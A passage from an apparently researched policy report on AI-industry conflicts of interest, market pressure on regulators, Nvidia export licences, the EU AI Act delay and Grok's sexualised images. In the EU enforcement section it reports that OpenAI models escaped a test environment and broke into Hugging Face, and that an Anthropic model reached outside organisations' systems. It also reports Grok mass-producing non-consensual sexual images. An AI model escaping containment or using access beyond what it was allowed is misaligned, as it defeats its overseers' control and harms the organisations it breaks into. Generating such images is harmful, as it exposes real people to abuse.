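Public Citizen proposes the two-year recusal, and wants agencies to issue waivers only for cause and list them in one public database. Existing recusal duties are shorter. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office pointed out in a letter to 16 inspectors general that senior Trump officials' duties were lapsing after 12 months. The four-year hiring ban comes from a bill Warren promoted in 2019. The ban would directly address the behaviour Tabakovic and Wollmann found, but would also deter engineers in their thirties from joining the government, and could remove the incentive that seems to have made some SEC lawyers tougher.

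Sacks's conflict of interest came from shares he still owned, so recusal from former employers' business would have done little, but selling the shares would have resolved it. Ordinary officials can postpone capital gains tax if they sell assets to avoid a conflict and reinvest in approved ones, such as broad funds. Special government employees don't qualify. Extending the tax relief to those who make policy, and requiring them to sell in return, would cost the Treasury little and still allow investors like Sacks to serve. For advisers with no government post, the only practical check is a record of whom the president meets. The Obama and Biden administrations published White House visitor logs, but these don't cover telephone calls.

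## Falling markets as a reason not to act: the bailout debate and Nvidia's export licences

Even if David Sacks had removed his personal conflict of interest by selling all his AI shares, he would still have had reason to fear a fall in AI share prices. Such a fall can reduce a government's tax revenue, slow growth and lose it votes, whether or not its officials own shares. This gives business a structural power over government that seldom leaves a record, but it did in two American episodes. In November 2025, Sacks wrote that the country could not afford a reversal of AI investment. A year later, Trump said he had stopped a market collapse by helping Jensen Huang return as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

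### How much depends on AI shares

Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's launch in 2022, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). Their value more than tripled while the rest of the market rose by about half. Those figures imply that the seven made up roughly a quarter of the market by early November 2026. Their share of the S&P 500, an index of large companies that many retirement funds track, would be nearer 30%, because the index leaves out smaller firms. A worker with $100,000 of retirement savings in an S&P 500 fund would therefore have about $30,000 in the seven.

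The Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances found that 58% of American families owned some shares, mostly through retirement accounts. But most of these families own little. The richest tenth of families hold roughly 85% of stock wealth, according to *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026). A crash would therefore frighten many voters, even though the richest families would bear most of the losses.

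Estimates of what AI adds to economic growth vary widely. Furman, who once chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) puts AI's share at a third. Furman now estimates, however, that building data centres has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%.

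Imports explain most of the gap. GDP measures what a country produces, so a $30,000 chip from Taiwan adds $30,000 to investment and subtracts the same amount as an import. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that was imported equipment. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve economists found AI spending added 0.73 percentage points to first-quarter growth of 2.1%, or about a third. Net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.45 points. Subtracting these imports from AI's contribution leaves about an eighth of growth, which is slightly too low because some of the computers had nothing to do with AI. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also found that imports shrank AI's contribution in 2025.

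The popular figures also leave out what would have happened without the boom. With the economy at full employment, extra demand from data centres keeps interest rates higher, which discourages house-building and other investment. Even in 2025 Furman thought that, without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have replaced about half of the growth that came from AI. The estimates also measure different things, because 0.3% is the total effect on the size of the economy after more than two years and 92% is a share of six months' growth.

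Furman puts the effect at 0.6% once the stock market boom is included, because people spend more when their shares rise. If data centre construction and the share gains both reversed, he estimates that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second, "nothing resembling a recession". UH News' *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (2026) reports a similar view from the University of Hawaiʻi. Furman's estimate comes from a single model, which assumes that busts work like booms in reverse, and a financial panic could be worse. But by his estimate, share prices matter about as much to the economy as the data centres do.

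### "No federal bailout"

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, started a debate about bailouts on 5 November 2025. OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years, while its revenue was running at roughly $20 billion a year. Friar told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped banks, private equity and perhaps government would help with the financing, and she spoke of a government "backstop", meaning a guarantee. The government repays guaranteed loans if the borrower can't, so lenders charge less interest and taxpayers carry the risk.

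A guarantee would also have given the government a new reason not to act against OpenAI. Any safety rule or lawsuit that cut the company's revenue would have made it more likely that OpenAI would default and the Treasury would have to pay.

Friar withdrew the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point. Sam Altman said the next day that the company did not have or want guarantees for its data centres, though it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories. OpenAI had sought other help in a letter of 27 October, which urged the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres.

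Sacks responded on 6 November that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He wrote that the United States had at least five major frontier developers, and that if one failed, others would take its place. The promise was easy to make because OpenAI had already dropped the idea.

On 24 November he made a different argument. Citing a Wall Street Journal report that AI-related investment accounted for half of GDP growth, he wrote: "A reversal would risk recession. We can't afford to go backwards." The two statements are compatible, since someone who believes both would let a single developer fail but resist any rule that might scare investors away from AI developers in general.

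Most claims about structural power rest on guesses about officials' thinking, but Sacks, the White House's main adviser on AI, made the economic argument publicly while in office and drew a conclusion about policy from it. Less than three weeks later, Trump signed the order against state AI laws. Sacks had largely written that order.

The post still doesn't show that this argument determined any policy. Sacks named no rule that he opposed because of it, and he already objected to state AI laws on other grounds, so he may have picked up a new argument for a policy he wanted anyway. He was also writing about investment and recession, which any economic official ought to worry about, not about protecting shareholders. By Furman's figures, he was too pessimistic, but that matters less for judging his motives, because officials act on the numbers they believe.

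### The tariff pause of April 2025

The best-documented case of markets changing American policy is the tariff pause of April 2025. On 2 April Trump announced tariffs on imports from nearly every country, and the S&P 500 fell 12% in four trading days. Trump held firm at first and compared the tariffs to medicine. On 9 April, hours after the higher rates took effect, he suspended most of them for 90 days but raised those on China. The index rose 9.5% that day.

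The bond market seems to have influenced Trump more than the stock market did. When shares fall, investors usually buy US government bonds for safety. They did so for the first few days but then began selling bonds too, and the yield on ten-year bonds rose from about 4% to about 4.5% within days. A higher yield makes government borrowing more expensive, and the selling suggested that investors had begun to doubt American debt itself. Trump told reporters he had been watching the bond market and that people were getting "a little queasy". Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser, said the bond market had made the decision more urgent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed instead that the pause had been Trump's strategy all along. Trump's account is more believable because it made him look less in control.

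This weakens the pause as a precedent for AI. If AI shares collapsed, investors would probably move their money into government bonds, and the government's borrowing costs would fall. Trump would face angry shareholders without the bond-market pressure that seems to have changed his mind about tariffs. However, Madhani and Rugaber say he treats the stock market as the ultimate judge of his leadership, and report that market swings have also shaped his decisions on the war with Iran.

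In *The Economics of the Fed Put* (2021), Anna Cieslak and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen found that since the mid-1990s, poor stock returns have predicted interest-rate cuts by the Federal Reserve. Records of the Fed's meetings showed that policymakers mostly worried that shareholders who had lost money would spend less. Responding to changes in spending is part of a central bank's job, so the finding doesn't show that a safety regulator would react to falling markets in the same way.

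Craig Brown and Serdar Dinç's *Too Many to Fail?* (2011) deals more directly with forbearance. They studied failing banks in 21 emerging economies during the 1990s and found that a government was less likely to close or take over a failing bank when the country's other banks were weak too. The effect was stronger for large banks and for governments with large budget deficits. If AI regulators behaved similarly, they would be most lenient during an industry-wide slump, even towards a company they would have punished in a good year. Banks are a special case, however, because closing one can start runs on others and leave the government to pay.

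### Nvidia's licences

Nvidia dominates the market for the chips that train and run AI models. The US Commerce Department decides which of these chips Nvidia may sell to China, and it has changed its decision several times.

| Date | Decision | Government's share | Nvidia's shares at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 chip, in effect a ban | None | Already weak, then down 6.9% in a day |
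| July–August 2025 | Licences promised for the H20 | 15% of sales | At record highs |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Licences allowed for the stronger H200 | 25% | Far above their April level |
| November 2026 | New limits on data centres abroad | None | Falling after Huang resigned |

The H20 was a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier export limits. Officials told the company about the new licence requirement on 9 April 2025, the day Trump paused the tariffs. Investors found out on 15 April, when Nvidia disclosed that it expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on unsold inventory and cancelled commitments. Its shares fell the next day, reducing its market value by nearly $190 billion.

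In July, after Huang met Trump, Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licences. Trump confirmed in August that the government would take 15% of the revenue, and said he had first asked for 20%. The deal was legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for licence applications. It also raised very little, since Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20.

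The government found a better legal route for the H200, because it could collect the 25% as an import duty. Nvidia's supplier makes the chips in Taiwan, and the January 2026 rules required independent testing in the United States before the chips went on to China. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China in the third quarter of 2026. By 17 November it had stopped shipping these chips, and its forecasts assumed no further sales of them to China.

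### What a share of sales does to a licence decision

Before these deals, refusing Nvidia a licence cost the government only some tax on the lost profit. With a 25% share of sales, the government also loses up to $600 million if it refuses $2.4 billion of them. It therefore has a financial interest in sales whose security risk it judges.

The money is too small to explain much, since even four such quarters would bring in about 0.05% of federal revenue. The effect on bargaining is more serious. Once the government has licensed one chip in return for a payment, Nvidia can ask why it can't have the same deal for the next, and officials will find it harder to refuse on security grounds alone. Trump can also present the payments as a victory, which makes it embarrassing to withdraw the licences that produce them.

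A government shareholding in Nvidia would create a much larger stake. *Trump Says He "Stopped A Market Collapse"* (Tiarsmith, 2026) cites a Semafor report that senior White House officials have said Trump's talk of taking one deserves serious attention, although nobody has proposed it to the company. The government already owns about 10% of Intel. A similar share of Nvidia would have been worth about $370 billion in late November 2026. If the shares then fell as far as they did after the H20 ban, the government would lose about $25 billion on paper in one day, far more than it could hope to earn from licences. The Chinese state's holding in Alibaba at the time of its offering was tiny by comparison.

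### Controls that came in bad markets

Officials do not seem to have relaxed export controls to support share prices, since they did not relax them when prices were falling. They imposed the H20 ban during the worst market turmoil of 2025, and promised licences days after Nvidia had become the first company worth $4 trillion. The Biden administration had also accepted heavy losses for Nvidia's shareholders. The shares fell almost 8% in a day in September 2022, when the company disclosed new licence requirements, and almost 5% on the day in October 2023 that officials tightened the rules.

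The rule of 16 November 2026 is an even clearer counterexample. It came four days after Huang resigned, during a slump that took at least 18% off Nvidia's shares. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the rule aims to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries' data centres. Sellers must check who owns or controls their customers. They also need licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department saw a high risk of diversion. Officials could have waited for calmer markets, but instead they used an emergency procedure that let them skip the usual public comments.

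The rule doesn't fit a simple trade explanation either. It came in the week of Trump's planned visit to China, and officials were preparing for Chinese retaliation, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). The scandal around Huang most likely explains the timing, because it had made further delay hard to defend.

Trade helps explain why the government relaxed the rules in 2025. China had restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, which carmakers and weapons manufacturers need, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the H20 licences were part of the deal to get the magnets back. In November 2025, as part of a truce with China, the government also suspended for a year a rule that extended export restrictions to companies majority-owned by blacklisted firms. Officials openly gave diplomacy as the reason for this forbearance.

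There was also a security argument for selling the chips. Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology so that they wouldn't switch to chips from China's Huawei. Opponents replied that a shortage of computing power was one of the few things holding Chinese developers back, and that Nvidia's sales would ease it. The dependence argument lost some force when Chinese officials told companies not to buy the H20, because a government that wants its own chip industry can limit imports itself. But many people who owned no Nvidia shares believed the argument, and Huang had been making it for years. The 2025 licences therefore seem to have resulted more from trade bargaining and Huang's access to Trump than from fear about the stock market.

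### Huang's resignation and return

The market explanation is much stronger for what happened to Huang himself. He resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of several affairs. One was with Alice Huang, who is not related to him and was an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia's chips. American officials suspect her of having worked for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Huang denies having passed her sensitive information.

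Nvidia's board at first refused to take Jensen Huang back as CEO. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that the board reversed its decision on 23 November, and that Trump remarked, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." Trump had reportedly joined the directors' meeting by telephone the night before. Nvidia's shares rose more than 30% in a day and the S&P 500 rose 4.7%. The next day the shares fell 5.86%, to below their level before Huang's departure, according to *Jensen Huang Is No Longer the Trillion Dollar Man* (Yildirim, 2026).

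On 1 December Trump claimed that "we stopped a market collapse with our actions on Nvidia". The remark is good evidence that he thought he was protecting the market, particularly since other accounts agree, but he was boasting, so it is poor evidence that a collapse was coming. *Too big to fail* (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026) cites people familiar with the discussions who said that the slump had prompted Trump and his allies to push for Huang's return. One of them said, "Jensen is too big to fail." A year earlier Sacks had argued that no AI developer was indispensable, but people around the president were now saying that Huang was.

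Trump had other motives too. He worried that a Chinese firm might hire Huang, and he resented seeing a man lose his company over affairs. Huang had advised the White House and given generously to Trump's planned ballroom. His allies also tried to convince Trump that government insiders were working against Huang. Trump began pressing for Huang's return almost immediately, before most of the losses, which suggests that loyalty mattered from the start.

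Trump also owned Nvidia shares worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025. If he still held them all, a 30% rise would have given him a paper gain of roughly $4 million to $17 million. The White House says outside institutions manage the portfolio by copying stock indexes and that he has no influence over it. That would stop him from choosing when to trade, but he would still gain when the shares rose.

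The legal assurances that accompanied Trump's lobbying for Huang came closer to forbearance than the lobbying itself, since choosing a chief executive is the board's business. Officials told directors that Huang was not the target of a Justice Department investigation and that the government had no legal issues with him, according to a CBS News report quoted in *Trump's Campaign to Reinstate Disgraced Nvidia CEO Ignores National Security*, a critical commentary by Executive Watch (2026). The assurances did not cover Alice Huang. Mollman reports in *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* that Nvidia then announced that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had satisfied it that Jensen Huang's return posed no security risk.

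Federal prosecutors call someone a "target" when they have substantial evidence against that person and expect to charge them. A person can be within the scope of an investigation without being a target. If prosecutors had already looked into Huang and found nothing, the assurance was accurate. A senior official told Curi and colleagues that the intelligence never showed that he was compromised or had knowingly broken the law. But investigations of Nvidia's business were continuing, and any prosecutor who now found evidence against Huang would have to contradict the president, who has publicly called him "exonerated". No public evidence shows that anyone closed or delayed a case.

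### The Senate hearing of 3 December

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China, but that the company had obeyed the export rules. He also disclosed that Trump had called him twice while out of office (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). A Justice Department official has said the department has no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

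Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* records Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asking both what Huang had done and "why our government let him do that". Her target was the Commerce Department, and this is the most plausible charge of forbearance in the affair. The department had the power to restrict Megaspeed's purchases. Earlier in 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had sent senior officials a memo that included intelligence about Huang's relationship with Alice Huang. Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia reportedly came to $12 billion, and some of the chips may have ended up in China. Yet the department issued its new rule only after the story was public.

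Bessent, whose job gives him more reason than most officials to worry about markets, criticised Lutnick's inaction on television and called for a "dramatic shakeup" at Nvidia while its shares were falling. He softened his position the day before Huang's return. Concern about markets did not stop everyone in the administration from speaking out, but Bessent's retreat shows how hard it was to keep criticising once Trump had taken sides.

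Lutnick may have held back to protect Nvidia's value, to avoid upsetting trade talks with China, or because Trump liked Huang. His department may also have been unable to do much more. Its export control bureau had a budget of about $190 million in 2025 to police sales worldwide, and tracing chips through foreign data centres is slow. No public record yet supports one of these explanations over the others. The committee has authorised a subpoena to compel Lutnick's testimony if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

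## The European Union's delay of its AI rules

European officials have less reason than American ones to fear a fall in AI shares. The leading frontier developers are American, and the large European companies that the EU's AI rules affect, such as Siemens, went public long ago. The next European Parliament election is due in 2029. Even so, in July 2026 the EU postponed its main rules on high-risk AI by 16 months, six days before they were due to take effect.

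The delay gave companies more time, but it was not forbearance in the strict sense, because lawmakers changed the date before any regulator had the power to enforce those rules. EU institutions had to argue for the delay and vote on it, which leaves more evidence of their motives than there would be if an agency had not enforced the rules and had not explained why.

### What the EU postponed and what it kept

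The AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It allows "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, education, border control and critical infrastructure, only under certain conditions. A company selling software that ranks job applicants, for example, must check its data for bias, keep technical records, test the software's accuracy and make sure a person can overrule it.

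Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have different duties. They must document each model and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
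| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on sale |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | None | December 2026 |

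The EU added the last ban while the Commission was investigating sexualised images made by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. The amendments also gave a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). So frontier developers got little relief for their models. The amendments mainly helped companies that sell AI for specific uses, including American software firms as well as European manufacturers.

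### From "no pause" to a new timetable

Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, called the AI Act a burden on European companies in a September 2024 report on competitiveness. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, Europe's best-known model developer, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. The Commission refused. It was still denying that it was considering a pause in late October, according to *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025), but it proposed one on 19 November.

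The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several technology laws. Once the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other guidance were ready, companies would have had six months to comply with the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems and twelve months for AI in products. Without that confirmation, the rules would have applied from December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

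The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, both had to agree. They dropped the link to standards and kept only the latest possible dates. *Artificial Intelligence*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), calls this a "fixed timeline".

The rules for factory AI were harder to settle. On 23 April 2026 the governments refused to weaken them, which put them in conflict with Parliament, according to Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026). Talks failed that month (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). In the deal of 7 May, the governments gave way and agreed that machinery law, rather than the AI Act, would govern AI in factory machines unless a failure could directly endanger health or safety. The Council adopted the text on 29 June, and it came into force on 27 July (Garrigues, *The AI Digital Omnibus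 Regulation has been published*).

### Were the missing standards a good reason?

The Commission defended the delay by saying that companies needed standards before they could comply. The AI Act uses general terms such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and standards turn these into tests that an engineer can run. A company that follows an official standard is also legally presumed to have complied. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* attributes the postponement partly to the wish to have standards and guidelines ready first.

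The lack of standards was a real problem. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for them in 2023, but the bodies missed their April 2025 deadline. Without standards, a small firm might pay lawyers to guess what the law meant, then pay again when the standards came out. Many national authorities weren't ready either. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for enforcement, although the deadline had been August 2025, according to a parliamentary briefing cited by the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai.

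The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl object in *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) that the delay lets companies keep releasing risky systems without the Act's safeguards for at least another year. They also call delay a familiar lobbying tactic that gives companies time to ask for weaker rules. A February 2026 statement from the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, *AI Act delay is not enough*, supports the point about lobbying, since it urged lawmakers to secure the postponement quickly and then make room for deeper reform.

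The legal argument for waiting is also weaker than it sounds, because standards help companies comply with a law, but the law can bind them without standards. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, advises machinery makers that they must assess risks using the current state of technology even before the official standards for their sector appear. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 without official standards, less than a month after the Commission published a voluntary code of practice explaining how to meet them. The Commission was also responsible for some of the missing guidance, having missed its legal deadline of February 2026 to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

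Missing standards therefore justify some delay, but they don't explain everything in the final law. Companies will have until December 2027 even if the standards arrive early that year. If the standards are late again, the rules will apply without them, which the Commission had said would be unworkable. Lawmakers may have preferred fixed dates because they make planning easier. The exemption for factory machines has even less to do with standards, because it changes which law applies rather than when it applies.

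### What the lobbying figures measure

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl have counted technology companies' spending on EU lobbying every two years since 2021. They use the EU's Transparency Register, where lobbyists declare their budgets, usually as a range, and add up the lowest figure in each range, according to *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*. Their total rose from €97 million a year in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of technology lobbyists, counted as full-time posts, rose from 699 to 890, according to The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*.

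The groups' 2026 figure of €73 million covers only the 23 technology companies and associations that each declared at least €1 million, so it does not necessarily mean that spending fell. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) reports that declared spending by the largest technology lobbyists has risen 57.8% since 2020.

These are the best figures available, but officials check few of the declarations, and the groups found at least 16 large budgets in the register that looked implausibly high. The totals also cover every digital issue, from online advertising to cloud computing, so they don't show how much companies spent on the AI Act.

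Access to officials is more relevant. Marinescu's *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (2025) reports that technology lobbyists held 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the European Parliament in the first half of 2025, or about three per working day. AI was the most common subject, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). While drafting the omnibus, the Commission also held five workshops on how the existing rules worked in practice. Of the 138 participants, 114 came from companies and nine from civil society groups. Officials will naturally ask the companies that have to follow a rule how hard it is to follow, but those companies are unlikely to mention who would be hurt by a delay.

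Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also compared the text of the omnibus with companies' written demands. DIGITALEUROPE had asked for the high-risk rules to start at least 12 months after the standards were published, and CCIA, another association with large American members, had made a similar request about the whole Act. The Commission proposed a delay tied to standards, though with shorter periods for some systems. It also proposed deleting the rule that companies must publicly register a system when they decide it is not high-risk after all, and DIGITALEUROPE had requested this too. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) counts close matches for seven of the eight changes the groups examined, including changes to privacy law.

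The figure of seven out of eight is less conclusive than it sounds because the groups chose the changes and did not count the demands that the Commission had rejected. Meta had asked for a pause in both the implementation and the enforcement of the AI Act and did not get one for general-purpose models. Officials and lobbyists could also have reached the same idea independently because the standards were late. The comparison is good evidence that the Commission adopted positions the industry favoured, but weaker evidence that lobbying was the reason.

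### Threats from Washington

American officials openly put pressure on the EU. In August 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats to work against the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose technology rules hurt American companies. Some companies encouraged this. According to LobbyControl, Meta's Joel Kaplan said in February 2025 that the company would ask for Trump's help when it felt EU rules discriminated against it. On 24 November Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules, but the Commission had proposed the AI delay five days earlier.

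Trade threats were probably not the main cause of the delay, because the EU did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which fall mostly on American companies. It gave its most specific concession to makers of industrial machinery, a field in which Germany is strong. Trade pressure may have made officials more willing to soften digital rules in general, but no public evidence shows that it decided the AI Act's new dates.

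The threats seem to have mattered more in a case about Google. LobbyControl reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen stepped in to postpone a €1 billion fine on the company in March 2026, reportedly to avoid American retaliation. The fine was for breaking the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms treat rivals. If the report is right, this was forbearance in the full sense. But LobbyControl campaigns against corporate influence, and it relies on unnamed sources for the motive.

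### Siemens and the fear of falling behind

European manufacturers had more obvious success. At a trade fair in Hanover in April 2026, Chancellor Friedrich Merz, with Siemens executives beside him, promised to free industrial AI from the EU's "regulatory straightjacket". Germany led the push for the machinery exemption, and Siemens was among the companies that lobbied hardest to weaken the AI Act, according to The Next Web's *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash*. Lobbying by a large employer, backed by its home government, explains the exemption better than any other cause discussed here.

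Weeks after the deal, the Commission made Siemens's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, its unpaid envoy for industrial AI. Snabe agreed to suspend advisory and board roles at Google Cloud and the software company C3.ai. The Commission said it had checked him for conflicts of interest but did not publish its findings. The appointment came after the deal, so it can't have caused the exemption, but it could influence what the EU does next.

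Many European politicians also believed that strict rules would leave Europe further behind the United States and China. Draghi's report had made that case before most of the lobbying described above, and von der Leyen declared in February 2025 that Europe was "open for AI and for business". This is close to the structural power that Lindblom described, though it need not involve share prices. But the companies made the same argument, so it is hard to tell how far politicians already believed it and how far lobbyists persuaded them.

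### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, order changes and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff.

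The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 developers and covered safety, copyright and transparency (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

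That summer, OpenAI's models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who had helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI break-in from a company blog post. The AI Office decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies formal questions, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

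By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that a spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission may not have the power to punish either company. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under its new powers, but four months is a short time for a case of this kind.

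### Delay without a share offering

The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, revealed in mid-October that the Commission had put questions to Anthropic, about a month before the company sold shares to the public. Unlike Alibaba's investors in 2014, Anthropic's could therefore take the questions into account. If a formal investigation opens in December, the time spent reading the companies' replies would explain the date at least as well as a decision to wait until Anthropic's offering was over. The Commission has been handling OpenAI's case at the same pace, and OpenAI had no offering that month.

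The EU postponed its high-risk rules six days before they were due to take effect, with no large share offering to protect and no European election approaching. Late standards, pressure from manufacturers and worry about economic growth were enough to cause the delay. If California had postponed a safety law that late, with a large share offering a few weeks away, many people would have blamed the offering. The causes of the EU's delay can exist in the United States too, so an offering or election that is near when an American regulator holds back may be a coincidence.

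## Grok's sexualised images and the SpaceX offering

Unlike the EU's delay, the affair of Grok's sexualised images came shortly before a share offering, the largest in history up to then. In the winter of 2025–26 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people on the social network X, including some who looked like children. Authorities in Asia, Europe and the Americas had to decide within weeks how to respond to the same conduct. Five months later SpaceX, which by then owned both xAI and X, sold shares to the public. By the time of the offering, several foreign and US state authorities had opened cases, but no US federal agency is known to have announced one.

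### What Grok produced

In December 2025 xAI gave all Grok users tools for making and editing images, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). Anyone on X could ask Grok to undress a stranger in a photograph, and Grok's account would post the result publicly.

Briefly's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value* gives the usual estimate of three million sexualised images in 11 days. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. Both figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued. The group classified a random sample of 20,000 of the about 4.6 million images Grok had posted, then scaled up the results.

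Such a large sample makes the estimate of three million fairly precise. The estimate for children depends on only about 100 images in the sample, so it could be off by a fifth in either direction through chance alone. The definitions matter more than the sampling error. The group counted many pictures of people in swimwear or underwear, and it did not examine users' requests, so it could not tell how many images showed real people who had not consented. Its definition of sexualised images of children is also broader than the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. But even if only a tenth of the three million showed real people without their consent, Grok was still producing more than 25,000 such images a day.

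X had done little to prepare. Vergnolle found that the company's three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) never assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". Internal documents reportedly show that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

### What the company changed

X first responded, around 9 January 2026, by limiting the image tool to paying subscribers. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, said this was "not a solution", according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images*. On 14 January X announced technical measures to stop Grok from making some kinds of sexualised image, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*.

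These measures did not end the problem. Virginia alleges that people could still make the images through Grok's separate app and website. Reuters found that Grok kept producing them even when users said the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In the week of SpaceX's listing, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's site, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Regulators who had waited to see whether X would fix the problem therefore had evidence before trading began that it had not.

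### How the authorities responded

| Authority | First public step | Main power | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok, 10 January | Blocking | Temporary ban |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok, 11 January | Blocking | Restored access in January after X added safeguards |
| Ofcom (Britain) | Investigation, 12 January | Fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue | Case open, now limited to illegal content |
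| California's attorney general | Inquiry, 14 January | Lawsuit under state law | Cease-and-desist letter, 16 January |
| European Commission | Investigation, 26 January | Fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Case open |
| Virginia and Oregon | Lawsuits, 23 November | Penalties under consumer law | Cases in court |
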